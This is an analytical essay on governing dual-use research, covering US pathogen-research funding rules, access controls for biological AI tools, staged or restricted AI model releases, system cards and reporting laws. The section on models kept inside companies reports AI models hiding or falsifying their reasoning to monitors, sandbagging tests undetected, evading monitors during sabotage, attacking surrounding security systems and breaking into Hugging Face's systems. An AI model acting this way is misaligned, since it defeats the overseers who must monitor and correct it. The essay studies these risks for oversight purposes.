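In May 2024 the US government combined its rules on dual-use research and on enhanced pandemic pathogens into one policy, which was due to take effect a year later but never did. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, an executive order of 5 May 2025, the day before the start date, required the White House science office to revise or replace the policy within 120 days. The order also suspended federal funding for work that might count as dangerous gain-of-function research. NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) gives the replacement's release date as 28 July 2026, nearly eleven months after the deadline.

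The older rules managed risky research, whereas the new policy refuses to fund some of it at all.

| Research | Federal funding |
|---|---|
| Dangerous gain-of-function research, including the creation of mirror organisms | Prohibited |
| Research that could potentially have one of the seven dangerous outcomes | Only after an independent federal body has reviewed it to make sure that it falls outside the prohibited class |
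| Life sciences research in a country of concern, or elsewhere abroad by an institution or person of concern | Prohibited |
| Research that could pose a threat, in another country with inadequate oversight | Only after an assessment of the threat and of the institution's ability to oversee the work |
| Purely computational research | Allowed, unless it involves a country, institution or person of concern |

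The funding ban on mirror life came about nineteen months after the journal warning. Wain-Hobson reads the policy as also barring experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's, and the reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus.

A researcher whose project unexpectedly turns dangerous must stop and report it to her institution and funder within 24 hours. If she fails to recognise and report such work, she and her institution can lose federal funding for up to five years. The review body may also audit up to a quarter of researchers' declarations that their work is not dangerous. These duties partly address unexpected results like the mousepox one.

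The policy barely addresses publication. It does include information hazards among the harms an experiment could cause, and a project's safety plan can require the researchers to alert a journal before they submit a paper. A funder can therefore settle the terms of disclosure before the work starts, which the NSABB had urged in 2012. But the policy places no obligations on journals. Privately funded research is also outside the ban, although the U.S. government "strongly" encourages institutions without federal money to adopt equivalent oversight and warns that refusing may affect their chances of getting federal money later. Because the policy allows purely computational work, a study like Wittmann's would not need the review body's approval.

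The 2025 suspension continues until the funding agencies have issued their own guidance, due by January 2027, and the review system is running. Infectious-disease experts have objected that the restrictions could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks, as Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) reports. The NSABB split on much the same question in 2012, when it was reviewing two finished papers. Regulators now have to predict the benefits of experiments before anyone has done them. Stopping experiments in advance means they don't have to decide how to handle dangerous results, but they will presumably lose some useful ones too.

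### Controlling access to data and biological AI tools

American law strictly controls who may possess the most dangerous pathogens, but much of the information about them is public. AI has made this openness more worrying, because models trained on biological data may help design new pathogens. Iraola Iribarren (2026) reported for Euronews that more than 100 researchers had called for stronger safeguards on certain datasets.

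*Biological data governance in an age of AI*, a 2026 proposal in *Science*, would restrict only a narrow set of pathogen data and keep almost everything else open, with governments regularly reassessing the limits. Jaime Yassif, writing for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit organisation, explains that this need not mean removing anything from the internet. Trying to withdraw public data would probably fail and would hurt the health services that rely on them. But most of the data needed to train future biological models do not exist yet, so their producers can still decide who gets access. It is unclear whether controlling data on human pathogens alone would be enough.

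*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) applies the same idea to the models. It sorts tools into four levels of risk, from programs that predict which proteins interact to models trained on the genomes of high-risk pathogens. The checks on users range from none to documentation of each project and supervision by the user's institution. They also depend on how the developer offers the tool. Letting people use a model on the developer's computers is safer than giving them its weights, so the developer can admit more users.

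These schemes would be hardest to run during an outbreak. In early 2020 scientists around the world urgently needed to know how mutations affected the COVID-19 virus's ability to infect cells and escape antibodies. A tiered system might restrict that kind of data, and a committee that took a month over each request would have done real harm. A workable scheme would need an emergency procedure that laboratories in poorer countries could use. In a memo, EBRC (2026), an American consortium for engineering biology, argues that tiers can also increase openness, since agencies can safely share collections that they would otherwise hesitate to combine. This is plausible only for data that the public cannot already download.

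### What review at publication can still do

A journal that receives a finished paper on a dangerous virus cannot reduce the danger from the virus itself. The laboratory still has the virus, which could escape or be stolen. The journal can do little about what the authors' colleagues already know. Authors can also avoid journals altogether, or post a paper online the same day an editor raises concerns about it. At a National Academies workshop, a speaker named Gitter contrasted journals, which screen manuscripts, with the more open system in which scientists now share data, methods and AI models.

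Reviewers may also disagree about what is dangerous. In 2012, 18 NSABB advisers with access to the authors and to secret intelligence could not agree on whether one paper would help an attacker. An ordinary journal editor has far less expertise to call on. Diggans told the same workshop that the field needs more formal norms for deciding what counts as a significant information hazard.

Late review can still delay publication, which is useful if a specific defence is on its way. Wittmann's co-authors used the delay to repair the screening software. The H5N1 delay produced no vaccine, but it led the researchers to clarify what their viruses could do, which mattered a good deal to the vote. Reviewers can also have a finding published without its methods, provided that somebody can keep the methods and judge who needs them. For a result like Fouchier's, with no defence close and the main facts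 already public, a journal can do very little.

Funders can intervene before a dangerous result exists. The Bio Funders Compact, which three organisations launched in June 2024 and the National Academies workshop discussed, commits its members to considering biosecurity before they award a grant. Scientists have a strong reason to cooperate while they need the money, but once they have finished a paper, they want to publish it. Yet a funder reading the mousepox team's plan for a contraceptive could not have been expected to foresee the result, so journals will still receive some dangerous findings that nobody planned.

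## Releasing an AI model in stages or to a few users

A journal editor who holds back a dangerous paper loses one article, but an AI company loses sales if it holds back a dangerous model, because it sells the model as well as building it and finding its dangers. The company knows more about the danger than anyone outside, but it also has the strongest financial reason to conclude that release is safe.

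The company also can't remove the danger with a patch, as the maker of the hospital software could. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced Claude Mythos Preview, attributes that model's hacking ability to its general skill at coding and reasoning. Removing those skills would ruin the product. The company can train the model to refuse harmful requests and add filters, but the model still has the ability, and anyone who gets past these safeguards can use it.

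Rivals may soon have the same ability anyway. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap on its combined capability index was 8 points, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag varies by task, and was about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built furniture, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Four months is therefore only a rough guide to how long a hacking ability will stay scarce.

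One company's decision to restrict a model doesn't bind other companies. *Beyond the binary*, a study of open-weight models by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, gives an example from 2025. Anthropic warned that its closed model Claude Opus 4 might help people make weapons of mass destruction, while the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of a model that scored higher on combined benchmarks. Those benchmarks did not measure weapons risk, so the two models may not have been equally dangerous, but no common standard required anyone to check whether they were.

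### GPT-2 in four stages

OpenAI faced a mild version of these problems in 2019. It had trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in text from about eight million web pages, and the model could continue a prompt with several paragraphs of plausible prose. The company feared that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news stories, impersonate others online and mass-produce spam.

OpenAI therefore released GPT-2 in four sizes, starting with the weakest. The version it published in February had 124 million weights. Versions with 355 million and 774 million followed in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, came out in November. Between stages OpenAI looked for signs of misuse. It also shared larger versions privately with a few universities, which studied how to detect machine-written text and how extremists might use the model.

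Critics called the policy futile or a publicity stunt, and they objected that nobody could check claims about a model they could not run. Others could also rebuild the model. In June Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, said he had trained his own full-size version and would publish it, but he changed his mind after talking with other researchers, including some at OpenAI. In August Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two computer scientists from Brown University, published their own version, which they estimated would cost about $50,000 to train. Their release made Leahy's decision irrelevant after about two months, much as the unilateralist's curse would predict.

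When OpenAI released the full model, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Perhaps the delay gave people time to prepare, or perhaps GPT-2 was too weak to be worth misusing. The second explanation seems more likely, since the Brown version had been public for more than two months by then. OpenAI did not publish the weights of another language model until 2025. A company that keeps the weights and sells access has finer controls than model size, because it can choose who uses the model and what the model will do for them.

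### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. The model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, nearly all without human guidance. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash any machine running it by connecting to it. Another was in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without catching the flaw. Maintainers had fixed both before the announcement.

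Anthropic gave the model to defenders first, through Project Glasswing. Eleven outside organisations joined at the launch, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. It offered up to $100 million of free use and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

Anthropic's update *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by 22 May. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an earlier Claude model. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Anthropic did not say how many flaws its partners had fixed in total. Open-source maintainers had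 patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them, and some asked it to send reports more slowly.

On 2 June Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic stated in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that a general release would require safeguards that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. A week later it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. According to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), Fable 5 passes some high-risk requests about cybersecurity and biology to an older model instead of answering them. Anthropic offered Glasswing members Mythos 5, which has fewer restrictions.

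These two announcements are hard but not impossible to reconcile. Anthropic and outside testers had been attacking Fable's safeguards for weeks, and a filter that blocks much legitimate security work is easier to build than the precise one Anthropic had described. But the statement of 2 June gave readers no reason to expect a public release seven days later.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI let the public use GPT-6 Astra but limited what the model would do for them. Astra was the first model the company rated "Critical" for cybersecurity under its safety framework. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches this level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a protected target given only a general goal. In one expert test, Astra built a series of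 exploits that let it run commands on a computer as soon as the browser opened a single file.

OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened the safeguards. When its testers tried to trick the models into helping with cyberattacks, GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, refused 59% of the requests and Astra refused 91.5%. At that rate, an attacker who made 20 independent attempts on Astra would have about an 83% chance of getting at least one through. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI also filters requests and monitors accounts, but the calculation shows why it could not rely on refusals alone.

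OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September to organisations in Daybreak, its access programme for defenders. Paying ChatGPT users and outside developers were due to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). At first only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced security work. OpenAI promised to extend this access next to Daybreak Blue, the lower of the programme's two tiers, but had not done so by late November.

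| Access in late November 2026 | Who can get it | What Astra does for them |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Users and developers whose accounts include Astra | Reviews and patches code and analyses threats, with the usual refusals |
| Daybreak Blue | Approved individuals and organisations | The same; refusals are reduced only on some other models |
| Daybreak Red | Businesses with a separate approval | Refuses less when asked to develop exploits or test the defences of systems they are authorised to attack |

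### Who gets access, and when

Anthropic chose Glasswing's members mainly by how much harm an attack on them would do. For most of those it added in June, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. OpenAI relied more on checking who applicants were. In April it was opening its programme to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI opens its cybersecurity model to thousands of defenders*. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) lists identity checks, monitoring, limits on approved use and signed legal statements among its controls.

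Anthropic's approach protects many people per account but can miss a skilled researcher who works alone. OpenAI's approach can admit that researcher, but proof of identity is weak evidence of intent. Under both approaches, each new user gives attackers another possible route to the model. These small risks add up, as they do in a large embargo. If each of 200 organisations had an independent 1% chance of letting an attacker in, the chance of at least one lapse would be about 87%. A lapse does less lasting damage than a leaked secret because the developer can cut off a careless customer. Still, Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need such tools, and it can hardly vet them all as closely as its first 50.

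In August Anthropic began to offer some customers results from Mythos 5 without direct access to the model. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a service that uses the model to scan a customer's own code and returns flaws with suggested patches. The customer can't instruct the model to write an exploit. This is probably the most promising idea in either programme, but anyone can copy open-source code and submit it as their own, and a precise description of an unpatched flaw is also useful to an attacker.

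The head start ends when attackers get a comparable model, whatever the developer intends. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have one within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. Based on Epoch AI's four-month lag, counted from the April announcement, the head start would have ended in August.

Whether that is long enough depends on who makes the repairs. Mozilla has paid staff who can change Firefox themselves. Other companies used Anthropic's publicly available scanning tool, with a model weaker than Mythos, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, mostly in their own code. Those flaws were presumably less serious on average than the 530 Anthropic had reported to open-source maintainers, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Even so, they suggest open-source projects needed more people to write patches at least as much as they needed a stronger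 model.

A developer could widen access on a fixed date, once most of the known flaws have patches, once its safeguards pass a stated test, or once a rival releases something similar. Anthropic made wider access conditional on better safeguards but did not specify how good they had to be, and OpenAI gave no date for Daybreak Blue. A hospital waiting for access to these models therefore had no date to plan around, unlike one waiting for a software embargo to end.

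Governments can also restrict access. On 12 June the US government barred all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To comply, Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that officials seemed worried about a way around Fable's safeguards. The company had seen this workaround reveal only minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. The government began to restore access two weeks later. In the meantime, defenders also lost access to Mythos 5, although Anthropic's other models stayed available.

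Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that models often refuse requests from defenders without special access. In OpenAI's own test of advanced security requests, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with standard access and 2% under Daybreak Blue, while a specialised model reserved for Daybreak Red completed 95%. Individuals cannot apply for Red, so the researcher who found the hospital flaw could qualify for Blue and still be refused when she tried to prove that an exploit worked.

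### Favouritism, market power and publicity

Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, according to Axios. A security firm with access can find flaws that its competitors miss, so the developer's choice affects which firms win customers. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) notes that Anthropic declined to name the organisations it added in June. This makes it hard for outsiders to check whether the company followed its own criteria. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) nevertheless cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU agency ENISA had received access.

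Four employees of the American cable company Comcast argue for public rules in a paper from Aspen Digital, a programme of the Aspen Institute. They say that no developer knows all the software that telephone networks, power stations and banks depend on, so a developer that chooses privately who gets access will leave gaps. They want a framework like the one for coordinated vulnerability disclosure, which would settle who is eligible, what participants must do in return, who gets access first, who coordinates and who writes the rules. Comcast runs communications networks and would probably benefit from such rules, but the argument about gaps is sound.

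The developers also profit from restricted access. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI regards defensive security sales as a critical source of revenue. Anthropic planned to charge Glasswing members for Mythos Preview once the free credits ran out. A customer that has found hundreds of serious flaws with a model will be reluctant to give it up, especially if attackers may soon have something similar.

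The evidence of danger is much better for Mythos Preview than it was for GPT-2 in 2019. Maintainers have confirmed and patched flaws that people had missed for decades. Anthropic also reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the simulated multi-step attacks that the UK's AI Security Institute uses as tests. The suspicion that GPT-2's limited release was a publicity stunt still applies to Mythos Preview, because calling a product too dangerous to sell is very effective advertising. Anthropic may have enjoyed the attention even though the ability was real.

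It is less clear how much safer the defenders have become, since Mosk found no change in how many of their flaws attackers exploited. The restriction may still have helped, because an open release in April might have let attackers use thousands of flaws before anyone had patched them. Restricting the model was reasonable given that risk, but Anthropic did not have to choose the defenders privately. Developers could publish detailed criteria and let an independent panel hear appeals, as the NSA did for cryptographers, without giving attackers any useful information.

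### Models that stay inside the company

Some people in the industry now think the most capable models should not be released at all. Mills (2026) reported in *AI employees sound alarm* (Axios, 24 November) that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believe their companies can safely release their most powerful internal models. The companies were debating whether to reserve future models for internal use, and some insiders wanted them to stop training new ones. Mills's sources also described models that were difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and that hid their reasoning from the people monitoring them or wrote a misleading version of it.

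The story relies on more than two dozen unnamed sources, whom Mills describes as familiar with the internal debates. Readers cannot tell how many work at either company, how many of their colleagues disagree, or what the tests involved. Some unreleased models are clearly very capable, since one helped OpenAI produce proofs for hundreds of mathematical problems. OpenAI had also shelved the planned release of another, GPT-6.1 Astra, about two months earlier, but neither fact shows that the models are uncontrollable.

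OpenAI's published tests support the account's concern about monitoring. *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor through its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol was. When testers told it to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and it sometimes got past the monitors while carrying out sabotage. But it mostly did this when instructed to, and in other tests it broke safety restrictions less often than its predecessor. The stronger claims about unreleased models still depend on people whom outsiders can't question.

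An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company's responsibility begins in training and covers its own use of its models. The spokesperson added that Anthropic may slow down or hold back even when that is costly, and that it had delayed pre-training a recent model to improve security.

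Anthropic is right that internal use is still risky. A model in training can run programs, and if its isolation fails, it can attack computers outside the company even if no customer has access to it. In July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then built a simulation in which a model could either do a hard hacking task or attack the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried the attack in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. Astra's result is encouraging, but a simulation can't rule out bad behaviour in situations its designers didn't anticipate, particularly if the model can tell it is being tested.

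Thieves can also steal a model the company has never sold. OpenAI now encrypts the copies it saves during training and isolates them more strictly. Before staff use a model, it must also pass an alignment check, which tests whether it stays within its instructions. These measures reduce the risk of theft and accidents, but they do little to limit what the company itself might do with a capability nobody else has. Outside researchers can't look for problems in an unreleased model, and Californian law doesn't require a public transparency report on it.

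Keeping a model internal forever would also give up the benefit that Glasswing was meant to provide. If a rival released an equally capable model a few months later, defenders would not yet have used a comparable one to find their own flaws. A developer could reduce that loss by scanning important software itself and reporting the flaws to the software's makers, but it would then have to decide how much to reveal about the model.

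## Reporting an AI model's dangerous capabilities

When a company restricts a model or keeps it internal, most outsiders know only what the company writes about it. Developers usually publish a *system card* with each new model, covering its tests, abilities and risks. Anthropic also publishes a regular *risk report* on all its models, because the danger from each one depends partly on safeguards and security they share. Readers have to decide how far to believe a company that says its model can't help anyone build a new biological weapon.

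### What a useful report contains

If a developer reports only that its model scored 58% on a set of virology questions, a health official could do little with that figure. She would need to know what sort of attacker the developer had in mind, since information that would help a chemistry student may be useless to a state laboratory that already has it.

She would also need to know how hard the testers tried to draw the ability out, which researchers call *elicitation*. Public models refuse many dangerous requests, so a low score may reflect refusals rather than inability. Testers can use a copy of the model trained without the refusals, give it search tools and let it work for longer. The score is also hard to interpret without a comparison with people, because 58% is alarming if experts average 22% but unremarkable if students average 90%.

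The developer should compare the result with a *capability threshold*, the level of dangerous capability at which its safety framework requires stronger safeguards. It should preferably set that threshold before seeing the results. It should also state how confident it is and what it left out. Omitted tests matter as much as omitted details, because someone who reads about seven reassuring results can't tell whether there were also three alarming ones.

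### Reading the card for Claude Mythos 5.1

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers most of this list. The two are the same model, but Mythos has fewer restrictions and is available only to vetted users. Anthropic assessed the model against two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, make and use a known type of weapon that could cause a catastrophe. It reaches CB-2 if a well-resourced team could use it in place of one of the few world-leading specialists now needed to develop a new type of catastrophic weapon.

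Anthropic says it is hard to be sure whether the model has CB-1 abilities, but it treats the model as having them and so applies filters, access controls and protection against theft of the weights. This is a sensible way to handle doubt, because a developer that has already adopted the safeguards doesn't have to prove that the model needs them. CB-2 was harder to judge, but Anthropic concluded that the model does not reach it.

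| What a report needs | What Anthropic reported | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | An amateur with a known weapon; a well-resourced team with a new one | Whether these are the right threats |
| Elicitation | Mostly an earlier copy without refusals, with web search and research tools | Very little, since the public version blocks such requests |
| Human comparison | Expert scores on some tests; ratings by specialists | The scoring scale, but not the work that the specialists rated |
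| Threshold | Written definitions of CB-1 and CB-2 | Whether the wording has changed |
| Uncertainty | "Some uncertainty" about CB-2, with no probability | Whether the evidence supports that much confidence |
| Omissions | Summaries of the exercises, without the plans people made | Almost nothing |

The model scored high on the automated CB-1 tests of knowledge and planning. On a virology test with images, it scored 0.58, while experts averaged 0.221. On two long tasks about obtaining a pathogen, it scored 0.81 and 0.87, above the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable. On another CB-1 test, which involved designing DNA fragments that would get past the screening of orders, it met every criterion for only one of ten pathogens. Anthropic plans to drop this test because it doubts that the scores are good evidence of whether a design would work.

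The CB-2 judgement depends much more on expert opinion. Specialists developed attack scenarios with the model and rated its help from 0 to 4, where 4 means rare insights that few experts could provide. The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two of the chemistry experts thought it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. Nobody gave it a 4. Reviewers found scaling errors of a factor of ten or more and figures that were guesses, and the model rarely came up with new ideas.

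It's hard to conclude much when nobody on a small panel gives a model the top rating. Suppose that ten experts, chosen at random, each rate a model and none gives it a 4, the top rating. If a proportion *p* of all such experts would give it a 4, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^10, which is still 5% when *p* is about 0.26. So the result is compatible with a quarter of experts finding the model as good as a world leader. The reviewers' specific criticisms are better evidence than their ratings because they explain why the model would fail.

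In one exercise that suggests the opposite, five teams had 16 hours to work out how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Each team had a biologist with a doctorate and someone skilled at using language models. Two of the biologists specialized in plant disease, and the other three were general microbiologists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher on average, but the graders could not reliably tell the two groups' work apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. The firm that ran the exercise concluded that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise, and Anthropic agreed.

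That is close to what CB-2 describes. It falls short because the specialists were not world leaders and a plan on paper still has to work in a laboratory. Every team had the model, so the exercise can't measure how much the model contributed, although seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without it. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing a result that is hard to reconcile with its conclusion.

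The tests may also have failed to draw out the model's full abilities. In a test of CB-2 abilities, the model had to design RNA sequences, a task that 57 skilled people had also attempted. Anthropic limited it to two hours of tool use and a million tokens (short fragments of text). A well-resourced team could allow far more of both. Anthropic also thinks that some of the weaknesses reviewers found may be worse in the copy without refusals than in the finished model. If so, the exercises understated what the finished model could do.

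### Claude Opus 5.5 and the moving threshold

Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reached the same verdict, largely by comparing the model with Mythos 5.1. The two differed only modestly, and Opus 5.5 had not improved on several of the weaknesses that kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. Anthropic had judged Mythos 5.1 to be a modest advance on Mythos 5, and had called its June verdict on Mythos 5 much less clear than its verdicts on previous models.

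Each comparison with an earlier model may be fair, but a series of modest gains can add up to cross a threshold without any model card reporting a large increase. A developer can guard against this by repeating the full assessment at intervals and comparing the result with the threshold itself.

The CB-2 threshold has also changed. In April 2026, it meant significantly helping moderately resourced teams with expert support to make new catastrophic weapons, according to longform.social's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card*, a summary of Anthropic's card from that month. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for new biological and chemical weapons among the changes to its policy. By September, a model had to replace a scarce specialist to meet the threshold.

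Anthropic said in June that Mythos 5, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers. That is hard to distinguish from crossing the CB-2 threshold as worded in April, but it is compatible with staying below the threshold as worded in September. The September wording may well be better, since almost any good reference tool could "significantly help" an expert. Still, "below CB-2" does not necessarily mean the same thing in September as it did in April.

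A numerical threshold is easier to check. For automated AI research, Anthropic looks for a sustained doubling in its pace of progress that it can attribute to AI, and for models that can replace its senior researchers. But only Anthropic has the data to measure its own pace. In *Claude Opus 5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) complains that models already score near the maximum on the autonomy tests, which leaves the company relying on impressions.

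Outside testing helps with part of this. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, examined whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. It had ten business days of access and used five tasks. Anthropic did not pay for the work but could review and edit the summary, and METR approved the final text. METR states that it did not verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. Outside specialists also helped design and run the biological tests of Mythos 5.1, but Anthropic made the CB-2 judgement itself.

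### Telling people who can act

A public card is a poor way to warn defenders, because attackers can read it on the same day. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposes a private channel, based loosely on the one for software flaws and developed through interviews with 66 experts from government, industry, universities and other organisations. The channel works only until hostile groups both know that the capability exists and can get a model that has it, so its purpose is to give defenders as much time as possible before then.

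They illustrate it with a company whose half-trained model turns out to be able to find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure unaided. The process has five steps:

1. **The finder reports.** Here the finder is the developer, but it could also be a contracted tester, an independent researcher, a government evaluator or a whistleblower.
2. **A coordinator receives the report.** This would ideally be a government office with secure systems, technical staff and legal protection for those who report to it.
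3. **The coordinator sorts it.** Staff check that the finder has classified the danger correctly and decide which agency should have it.
4. **The lead agency verifies it.** In this case the cybersecurity agency CISA repeats the evaluation, finds it alarming and alerts the National Security Council. The developer meanwhile strengthens its security.
5. **Defenders use the time.** Agencies work with the developer to find flaws in power, water and other systems with the same model, and the owners fix them.

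A year later in this story, a hostile state builds a similar model and achieves very little with it.

The coordinator would need about $8 million a year to handle between 100 and 1,000 reports. If ten companies each tested for five capabilities every quarter, they would send 200 reports a year, or one for every $40,000 of the budget. That is affordable, but the estimate assumes that reports stay rare and that most are worth reading. Software maintainers now receive floods of automated flaw reports, and the coordinator could face the same problem. O'Brien and colleagues suggest prioritising reports from known experts and publicising how narrow the scheme is.

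Some capabilities have no obvious defender. The health department could handle reports of biological threats, but no agency is clearly responsible for a model that deceives its developers or copies itself. The coordinator would have to track such capabilities until somebody better suited took over. If a developer lost control of a model, the main defender might be the developer itself, which could contain the model or shut it down. Reporting would then achieve much less, because the warning would go back to the company that sent it.

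Companies may also keep quiet because they fear leaking trade secrets or damaging their reputation, and because the law can make reporting risky. A tester who gets a model to work out secret facts about nuclear weapons might break the Atomic Energy Act by receiving them, much as *The Progressive* faced legal action after showing the government its draft. The proposal therefore includes legal protection for those who report. It would also need a more precise definition of a dual-use capability, since a vague one leads cautious companies to report too much and others too little.

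*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that developers regularly report on planned training runs, near misses, safeguards and dangerous capabilities. Governments would receive all of this information. Other developers and independent experts would receive the information on risks and safeguards, but not commercially sensitive details of how the models work. Safety information is hard to separate from commercially sensitive details, because a method for making a model behave safely may also help make it a good product.

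Under their scheme, only developers that contribute information would receive any. This *reciprocity* gives developers a reason to take part, but a careless developer that refuses to join would miss warnings that could have made its models safer. An exception for urgent safeguards would reduce that risk while still withholding most information from non-members. The two proposals would work well together, with regular reports giving officials the background to understand an alarm and the clearinghouse deciding who should hear it.

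Neither exists in full. A 2023 executive order required developers to report some test results to the US Commerce Department. O'Brien and colleagues, writing while the order was in force, doubted that its legal basis, a power previously used for limited surveys of the defence industry, could support permanent reporting. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Britain's AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation can test models, but neither is responsible for passing findings to every agency that could act on them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, announced in 2025 that its members had agreed to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying capabilities, but companies outside the forum can miss those warnings.

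Claude Mythos Preview closely resembled the hypothetical model, but Anthropic chose the defenders itself. A coordinator with contacts in each industry could probably have found important suppliers that Anthropic missed. It would have had to work quickly, though, because open models were only about four months behind closed ones, whereas defenders in the story have a year.

### What the law requires

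California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework. With each new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and describe the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. For models used only inside the company, they must send confidential summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, which only the state's attorney general can seek.

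SB 53 lets a developer redact its published documents to protect trade secrets or public safety, but the developer must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. It also may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The law sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be, so a developer can comply by publishing a weak framework and honestly reporting that it followed that framework.

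New York's RAISE Act largely follows California's approach and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its maximum penalties are $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The EU's AI Act applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes to include any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. Developers must evaluate these models, reduce their risks and report serious incidents. They must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed or will pass the threshold, which can happen well before release. Developers that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice also agree to give the EU's AI Office a detailed report on a model's risks and safeguards, generally by the time they put the model on the EU market, but they don't need to report on models they never put on that market.

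European fines are much larger. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, 3% is $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times California's maximum for one violation. A company that size could treat the Californian fine as a small expense, although a public finding that it had misled people about a catastrophe would probably cost it more than the fine.

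### Attackers, rivals and advertisements

A detailed report can help attackers. Announcing that a model is good at planning an attack can draw their attention to that use, which is called an attention hazard, and a list of the model's mistakes could show a user which answers to double-check. Anthropic's card reduces this risk by giving scores, ratings and general descriptions without the plans or sequences behind them. Officials and vetted experts need more detail, which they can get privately. Keeping the details private also addresses most of the concern that rivals could learn from a full report which training methods work. A score alone still shows rivals that the capability is possible, but they can learn that anyway if the company sells access to the model.

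Stopping reports from becoming advertisements is harder. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) presents safety as a selling point alongside performance and a 40% saving in running costs. Its opening summary reports the best scores of any model so far on Anthropic's automated audit of behaviour. The system card adds that, when tested as an agent without its usual extra safeguards, the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model tested. Both statements can be true because the tests measure different things, but a customer who reads only the launch page would get a rosier impression than one who reads the card.

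A report can mislead even if every number in it is correct. Suppose a dangerous model has an even chance of failing each safety test, and its developer runs ten independent tests but publishes only five passes. A reader who thinks those were the only tests will calculate that such a model would pass all five just 3% of the time. In fact, the developer would have at least five passes to choose from about 62% of the time. Developers could largely prevent this by registering their planned tests with an outside body before they see any results, as drug companies do with trials.

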